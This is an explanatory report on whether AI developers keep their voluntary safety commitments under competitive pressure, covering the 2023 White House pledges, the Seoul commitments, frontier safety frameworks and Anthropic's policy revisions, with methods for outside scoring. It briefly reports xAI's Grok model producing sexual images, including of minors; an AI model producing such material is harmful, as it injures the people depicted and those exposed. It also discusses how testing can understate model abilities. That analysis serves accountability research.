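# Whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments under competitive pressure, and how outsiders can check

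## What AI developers have promised and what keeping it would mean

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that an AI company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it. Since 2023, most large AI developers have made several. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, stop building or releasing a model if they cannot reduce the risk. The promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of promises that companies made at a summit in South Korea, gives the signatories' shared definition of frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present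 in the most advanced models". That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so if a developer falls behind its rivals, its promises may stop applying to its new models without the developer having broken them.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Developers make their most detailed promises in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them part by part.

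Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. Developers most often set them for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. These tests understate what a model can do if the testers fail to draw out its full abilities, and seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to address this. The frameworks also describe safeguards, which limit misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others restrict who may use the finished product and for what. The remaining clauses, on governance, set out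 who inside the company decides, who checks the decision, and how the company may amend the framework.

METR found three of these elements in all twelve frameworks: safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the policy. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve developers have therefore reserved the right to change their promises, and four have not specified any circumstances in which they would stop development.

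If-then commitments link thresholds to safeguards. The developer promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these commitments as a key part of the frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model "High" in the biological and chemical category if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the rating is "Critical", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

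A developer can break a promise of this kind by releasing a model without the safeguards, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. It can also break it by failing to find, or declining to declare, that the model has reached the threshold, so that the safeguards are never required. Words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave much to the company's judgement in both cases. The conditions are no longer remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

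### The promises from 2023 to 2026

The first large set predates the frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, by the account of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook:

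- to red-team their models, which means to attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, with testers from inside and outside the company
- to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
- to invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images
- to publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model
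- to prioritise research on risks to society
- to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises differ in how firmly they bind. The reporting promise requires a specific act on a specific occasion, so an outsider can check whether the report exists. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is harder to check because there is no clear point at which a company has broken it. In the July text, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If a company's best model to date was slightly weaker than GPT-4, those promises would not apply to it. Wang and colleagues note that, for the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

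The commitments carry no penalty for signatories that break them, and Wang and colleagues, who later gave the signatories an average score of 53%, point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The only legal means of enforcement is indirect. A law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices and has treated broken public promises as such. This route is most useful against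 definite promises, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, observed that even a reward scheme that excludes many flaws in the models "arguably complies with the commitment".

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework from any company. The policy defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher numbers meaning stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It also promised procedures, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme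 emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

No outside body could penalise Anthropic under the policy for breaking it, so the sanction was reputational. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, argue that a release without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly a regulator's attention. They also admit they had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from the policy in February 2026.

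At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured commitments from sixteen companies that were structured much like the RSP. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, MLex (2025) reported. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds at which it would consider the risk intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would, "in the extreme", refrain from developing or deploying the model at all.

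The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides for itself when the exception applies. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

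The Seoul commitments have no penalty clause either, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as the list stood in late 2025, shows that twelve of the twenty signatories had published the frameworks they promised. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the known frameworks to 2025, the year of the deadline. Promising a public document by a set date therefore seems to have led many companies to act, though Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker evidence because they had adopted their policies before Seoul. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. *Evaluating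 AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve, found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to determine whether the company has kept them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, so some of the promises are now backed by law.

The latest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the accord at length. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training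 and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because none of its four layers contains a capability threshold or a condition for stopping. It improves on the 2023 and 2024 commitments by promising an outside auditor more plainly than they did, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or single method of testing. Like its predecessors, the Accord sets no consequences for failure. The president spoke of "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*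 (2026), and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set dates later, at a meeting with officials on 3 December 2026. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that month, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have the board committee's first review of compliance done by the same day.

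### The claim and its four questions

A company, a journalist or a regulator who looks back on this record will usually want to assert something of the following form:

> Developer X kept its published commitments from year A to year B while its rivals acted differently.

Judging whether an AI company kept a voluntary safety commitment under competitive pressure requires knowing what it promised, what it did, whether the promise changed in the meantime, and whether competition explains the result.

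What a company promised depends on the exact text in force at the time, including its scope and exceptions. In the 2023 commitments, for example, the phrase defining which models are covered greatly affects how much the companies promised.

Outsiders have more difficulty establishing what a company did, because most of the conduct happens inside the company. Wang and colleagues counted a promise as fulfilled only if they found public documents from the company showing it, and they concede that a company may have done the work without publishing anything. Missing evidence is therefore different from a breach, which is conduct that contradicts a commitment while it is in force. A developer can also keep an if-then commitment without doing anything, if its models never reach the threshold that would require it to act.

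Companies also rewrite their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from v1.0 to v3.4. One can ask whether Anthropic kept its pause commitment from September 2023 to the end of 2025, but not to the end of 2026, because it had no such commitment for most of that final year. A developer might follow every version while it was in force and still end up doing less than it first promised, so anyone who says a developer "kept" its promises needs to specify whether they mean the policy at the start of the period or the one in force at each moment.

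The last question is how competition affected whether the company kept its promise. A company may break a promise through carelessness or because a safeguard proved technically out of reach, whatever its rivals do. It may also keep a promise that required no sacrifice. The claim includes the phrase "while its rivals acted differently" because, if every competitor took the same precautions, the company's promise was not tested under competitive pressure.

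The argument that competition strains such promises rests on an ordinary collective action problem. A developer that holds back a model for six months to finish its safeguards bears all the losses from the delay, in customers and competitive position, while the public gains little safety if rivals release equally capable models in the meantime. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic made this case for its 2026 revision, adding that a careful developer that falls behind leaves the lead to less careful ones and loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Less visibly, the pressure can affect testing, because reaching a threshold triggers expensive duties and so gives the company a motive not to declare that a model has reached it.

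Companies still have several reasons to keep a promise even when rivals make none. A company that breaks a public promise loses trust, and it may prompt action by the Federal Trade Commission or speed up stricter legislation. Some promises are easy to keep, or describe what the company would do anyway. For example, the companies that signed the White House commitments called thorough red-teaming essential to building successful products. Competition can even raise standards. Anthropic committed in its 2026 policy to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards prove more effective, if it can do so at comparable cost.

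## Turning commitments into checks that outsiders can score

A developer's safety policy can run to dozens of pages, much of it background and reasoning. To check whether the developer kept it, an outsider has to list its separate promises and decide what would count as keeping each one. It is best to do this before looking at what the developer did, because a scorer who already knows the outcome will tend to read an ambiguous promise to fit that outcome.

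### From a policy to a list of promises

The scorer first saves a dated copy of every version of the text, preferably in a public web archive where others can check it. Companies overwrite their policies, and Wang and colleagues report that companies often withdraw old documents or leave them several layers deep in a website. A dated copy shows which wording was in force on the day of a disputed release.

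The next step is to copy, word for word, every sentence in which the company promises to do or not do something. Sentences that contain several promises need to be split. Qualifiers have to stay in, because a company that "may consider" a pause has not promised one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the twelve published frameworks use such phrases even for major decisions such as pausing development. A scorer can note these sentences but cannot later record a breach of them.

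Scorers then classify each promise by type. A one-off act, such as publishing a policy, is complete once the company has done it. A recurring procedure, such as testing every new model, must be carried out and scored again for each model. An if-then commitment requires nothing until its condition is met. An aspiration, such as "advancing privacy", sets a direction but has no point of completion.

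The scorer also writes down the event that makes the promise apply, the date by which the company must act, and the evidence that would show it had acted. Many clauses give no date, in which case the scorer has to choose a reasonable one and say so. Only then does the scorer turn to the company's conduct and assign one of six verdicts:

- Kept: public evidence shows that the company did what it promised by the deadline.
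- Kept late: the company did it, but after the deadline.
- Breached: the promise applied and the company did not do what it required, or did what it ruled out.
- Not yet triggered: the condition has not arisen, or the promise concerns something the company does not do.
- Withdrawn before it applied: the company removed the promise before its condition arose or its deadline came.
- Cannot be determined: the public evidence does not settle which of the other verdicts is right.

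"Kept late" is strictly a kind of breach, but it deserves its own entry because the public can still learn something from a safety report published three weeks after a release.

### Four promises worked through

| Promise | Type | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence that would show it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | One-off act | Signing | The summit in France, early 2025 | A dated public document |
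| White House, 2023: report the safety evaluations of significant new models | Recurring procedure | Public release of a model within scope | None stated | A report for each such model, with the evaluations in it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: do not deploy a model rated "High" for biological and chemical risk until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | If-then | The model reaches "High" | Before deployment | Test results, the date of the rating, and an account of the safeguards at release |
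| White House, 2023: "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Aspiration | None | None | The text specifies none |

The Seoul promise is the easiest to score. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed it in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, drew on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found no published framework from either company, so the verdict for both is "breached". Some other cases are less clear. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only in February 2025, so a scorer who holds them to the original deadline should explain why. xAI, another signatory, issued a draft and then a final version in August 2025. It kept its promise late if only the final version counts, but if a draft is enough, the verdict depends on whether the draft appeared before the summit.

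The reporting promise shows why the exact words matter. It covers "the safety evaluations conducted", including those for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as it is responsible to publish them. Microsoft published safety results for its Phi-4 model, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and Wang and colleagues gave it no point. A scorer working from the clause alone could reasonably disagree, because if Microsoft never ran such tests, it had no results to leave out, though it may have broken its promise to test for those risks. The text Microsoft signed in July 2023 also covers only models more powerful overall than any then released. Phi-4 is a small model, and if it falls short of that standard, the verdict is "not yet triggered".

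If OpenAI rates a model "High" and describes its safeguards, an outsider can rarely tell whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the usual verdict is "cannot be determined". If OpenAI rates the model below "High", the outsider can record "not yet triggered", but the entry should show that this verdict depends on OpenAI's own tests.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. If no model had reached the next capability level without the required safeguards by then, the promise counts as "withdrawn before it applied". Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for this, and a scorer who finds that insufficient should enter "cannot be determined".

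A general commitment to "empowering" trust and safety teams, which handle misuse of a company's products, is too vague for any conduct to clearly keep or break it. Wang and colleagues set their own test, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. The test is sensible, but the companies never agreed to it, so failing it doesn't show that a company broke its word. Aspirations like this are best listed separately from other promises, usually as "cannot be determined".

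### How the White House promises became a score

Wang and colleagues have carried out the fullest exercise of this kind so far. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. For the promise to protect model weights, for instance, they asked whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgements.

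The team used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Two authors separately scored all 480 cases, giving a source and a quotation for each. When their scores differed, all four authors discussed the case until they agreed.

The two scorers initially agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is generous for yes-or-no questions. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and full agreement. The paper attributes the disagreements to ambiguous commitments and uneven documentation. The researchers also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, after they had begun to see the evidence, which is a risk in any scoring exercise.

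Company scores varied widely around the 53% average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last at 13.3%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Forum membership itself counted as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, but this explains at most about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups.

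Scores varied just as widely between commitments. The average ranged from 17% for the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, to 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which, according to the paper, the market rewards anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

The highest and lowest averages depend on how the paper scored companies to which a promise did not apply. Half the companies make no models that produce sound or images, and the paper gave them full marks by default for marking content. The other eight averaged about 84%. On model weights, the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. As far as the authors know, Palantir does not develop frontier models. The 17% average and the count of eleven zeros treat it as having failed, but the detailed tables give it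 full marks by default, which raises the average to 22.9%. Under the six verdicts, Palantir would count as "not yet triggered" and be excluded, leaving fifteen companies with an average of about 18%.

### What to do when a company has published nothing

Wang and colleagues give a company zero on an indicator if they find no documents or if the documents they find fall short. They defend this by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly, have endorsed transparency, and control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They also accept that only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to say little about how it protects its model weights.

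A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. A company is scored on 30 indicators. Public evidence shows that it met 15 and failed 3, and it has disclosed nothing about the other 12.

- If silence counts against it, the company scores 15 out of 30, or 50%.
- If the scorer leaves out the undisclosed indicators, it scores 15 out of 18, or 83%.

The 50% figure assumes that the company did none of the 12 things it did not disclose. The 83% figure assumes that it did those 12 about as often as the 18 on record, which is probably too generous, since companies have more reason to publish what reflects well on them. Without such assumptions, the evidence shows only that the company met between 15 and 27 of the 30 indicators, so its true score is between 50% and 90%. In general, with *m* indicators met, *f* failed and *s* undisclosed, the range runs from *m*/(*m*+*f*+*s*) to (*m*+*s*)/(*m*+*f*+*s*).

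Counting missing evidence as zero also changes how companies compare with each other. Wang and colleagues publish their reason for each score, so anyone can recalculate the results. Adobe scored 37%, meeting 11 of 30 indicators. For ten of its zeros, the only reason given is that no relevant evidence was found, and without those ten indicators it would score 55%. Anthropic has only two such zeros, and leaving them out raises its score from 80% to 86%. The gap between the two companies shrinks from 43 points to 31.

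Even this correction is incomplete, because many of the remaining zeros reflect thin evidence rather than proven failure. Salesforce, for example, said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered the kinds of risk in the commitment. That item should be scored "cannot be determined". The same problem affects the study's best-known result, an average of 17% on model weights, which shows that companies disclose little about their security but is much weaker evidence of how secure the weights are.

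The paper gives a good reply to the argument that companies must keep their security measures secret. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Companies can therefore disclose something without giving much away, and one that publishes nothing is choosing to leave the public without evidence. This is a fair criticism of the company's openness, but it does not prove that the company broke its promise.

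How to score a company's silence depends on what it promised. If it promised to publish something and hasn't done so by the deadline, it has broken the promise. If it promised to do something internally, outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it did. Scorers should report how many promises were met, failed and undisclosed before giving any percentage.

### Grades for conduct and scores for text

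The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. The summer 2026 edition of its Index covers nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also draws on journalism, outside tests and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned.

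Seven outside experts grade this evidence. Each gives the companies letter grades in the domains that match their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore together count as much as the four on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

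Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety. The reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that the frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. They criticised four leading developers for weakening their pledges to pause. The letter grades look more precise than the method allows. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the Institute's summary table but a C+ in its text, and whether OpenAI's grade fell since the winter edition depends on which is used.

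The Institute handles missing information in more than one way. It does not grade companies' spending on security for model weights, because they rarely disclose it. In other areas, each reviewer decides how to treat missing information. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies. The lack of reports may mean that no retaliation happened, or that nobody felt able to speak up.

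The Index's main limitation as a check on kept promises is that it was built to measure something broader. The Institute defines only one of the 37 indicators, the one on the Seoul commitments, as a measure of adherence to voluntary pledges. Others cover safety benchmarks, military contracts, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company's grade can therefore change even if it keeps its promises no better or worse than before. For example, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. In the same edition, the Institute added indicators for military use and major incidents, and xAI failed to return the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition. xAI also received severe criticism for sexual images that its Grok model produced, including some of minors. Readers cannot tell from the ranking alone how much each of these contributed to the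 drop.

At the other extreme, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* ignores conduct altogether. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scored the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks
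- analysing them and setting limits
- treating them with safeguards
- governing the whole process

Each criterion is scored from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (the framework meets the highest standard). Firm commitments score higher than discretionary language.

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies did poorly on defining how much risk they would accept, and almost none committed to looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54% (the "peer ceiling"), three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying provisions their rivals have already adopted. The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

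### Three quantities that one score can hide

These exercises rank companies differently partly because they measure different things. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI's researchers explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release, and that Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. Broader assessments also give credit for research and published test results, so both rankings could be right.

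A score can measure how much a company promised, how much it has disclosed, or whether it did what it promised. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, company A might promise to publish full test results within thirty days of every release, and do so for eight models out of ten, while company B promises only to "consider" publishing and publishes nothing. A made the stronger promise and disclosed more, but it has two breaches and B has none. A table that counted only breaches would rank B first, which would encourage other companies to promise as little as possible.

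The opposite mistake is to give credit for a promise alone. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies without a safety framework gained some credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, promised at Seoul to publish the framework they still lack. One reviewer dismissed such signatures as generic.

Reporting the three quantities separately is more informative. In the invented case of 30 indicators, public evidence is enough to judge 18 (60%), and the company kept 15 of those (83%). Together, these figures show that the company has a good record where anyone can check it, but that outsiders cannot check 40% of what it promised. A rating of the text, like SaferAI's, would show whether the promises were worth much to begin with. For a claim that covers several years, the scorer has to repeat this for each version of the policy, because a high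 rate of kept promises means less if the company has been weakening them.

### Objections to scoring

A common objection is that the scores are subjective. SaferAI accepts that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately", which is the difference between 25% and 50%. It published its reasoning and the quotations behind all 780 judgements so that critics can change the scores they dispute. Wang and colleagues did much the same. This allows others to find and correct errors, though the judgements remain subjective. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, which makes its results harder to check.

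Weighting is a more serious problem. In the White House rubric, teaching citizens about AI counts as much as detecting an insider who might steal a model. A company could do well on the easy items while neglecting the few related to catastrophic risk. SaferAI's researchers weight their criteria by importance, but the weights are their own judgement, and each reviewer for the Index applies different weights. No formula solves this, but it helps to list the verdicts on the most important promises separately alongside any average, so that readers can see whether a company with 80% missed a trivial promise or the most important one.

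Companies can also object that the standard is unfair. The nuclear and aviation industries had decades to develop their practices, often by learning from accidents, while frontier AI companies have had a few years. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their best reply is the peer ceiling, because it compares companies with what their competitors have already put in writing. But it doesn't show whether a company kept its promises, since a company can keep every promise in a framework that scores 8%.

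If ratings reward well-written policies, companies may also write them for the sake of reputation and neglect the practice. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge this risk and cite the case of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card after committing to share its evaluation results. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, point to research on an index that has rated technology companies' respect for users' rights since 2015. By that account, the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their position. Such publicity is one of the few penalties outsiders can impose for breaking a voluntary promise, but it encourages good conduct only if the scores cover what companies do as well as what they write.

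The Future of Life Institute's and SaferAI's scores are not fully independent, so their agreement in placing Anthropic and OpenAI at the top is weaker evidence than it appears. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own reviewers do the grading. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which it ranked third. The researchers disclose this possible conflict of interest, and G42's score may well be deserved.

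All three exercises depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and journalism, partly so that every company would face the same test. Their method can catch a company that failed to publish a promised report, but not one that published a false report or skipped a promised test, unless the company's own documents reveal it.

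## When a company rewrites its commitments or ties them to rivals

A company cannot breach a promise it has already withdrawn, which makes amendments the hardest case for anyone checking voluntary commitments. Suppose a developer makes ten promises, keeps six, and deletes each of the other four a week before it would have applied. The developer has kept six out of six promises if the checker uses the text in force on each day. It has kept six out of ten if the checker uses the original text, but the other four count as withdrawn before they applied, not as breaches. A checker should report both figures, though neither shows whether the company had good reasons for the deletions.

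Companies sometimes have good reason to rewrite their commitments. They wrote their first policies before anyone knew much about testing models for dangerous abilities, and some of the tests they promised turned out to be poor. Each amendment therefore has to be judged on its own evidence. Anthropic's policy offers the most material because it is the oldest, has changed eight times, and has a public changelog.

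### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to version 3.4

Besides the promise to pause, Anthropic promised in version 1.0 of September 2023 to define the tests for ASL-4, the next level up, before it trained models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The point was to avoid training a more dangerous model without the means to recognise it.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also lengthened one of the intervals for full testing from three months to six and dropped a fixed sixfold margin between the current model and the threshold.

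Some of these changes came after Anthropic had missed the old requirements. On its update page, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and a three-day delay is trivial. Outsiders would probably never have found these lapses, so the disclosure counts in the company's favour. But the new rules would have permitted some of this conduct, so anyone who judged Anthropic's 2024 conduct only against version 2.0 would miss those lapses.

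Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped the promise about defining the next level's tests. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a better procedure, but Anthropic dropped the old promise less than two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. The policy's changelog records the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's update page describes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise without the one it replaced. Anyone checking the commitments therefore needs to compare the full texts.

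Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of attackers Anthropic must protect its model weights against. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from those attackers, meaning staff whom a capable government had recruited or coerced. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

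The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language, and the commitment to pause went with it. Williams and Freund list several other losses:

- Anthropic had promised security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing its most advanced future models. This standard, known as RAND Security Level 4 after the research organisation that defined it, became a recommendation to the whole industry.
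- The old policy had a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached it would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the duty.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks without explanation.

Existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not reach the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The report was part of what the threshold would have required, and the rewrite removed that requirement.

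By July 2026, Anthropic had made four more revisions, all smaller, and not all of them loosened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of its risk reports. The other three reworded two thresholds that models were approaching.

### Two thresholds that moved

One of these concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. A passage in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, dated 22 February 2026, still uses the older wording, in which the company was watching for models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In version 3.4, a model counts only if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. This means a well-funded team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would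 otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to the changelog, Anthropic made the change in version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, to better track the threat "of concern".

The new test is harder to meet in the most important respect, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. It is slightly easier to meet in another respect, because version 3.4 also includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the Roadmap passage refers to damage far beyond the pandemic's.

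Anthropic's models were probably close to the old threshold when the wording changed. The February passage lists the ability among advances that might come "in the next few months", and the revision came three months later. Also in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests available, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests could not show that the risk was high either. By then, crossing the threshold mattered less, because under version 3.0 and its successors Anthropic must respond by extending protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advising policymakers on specific dangers, but it does not have to stop.

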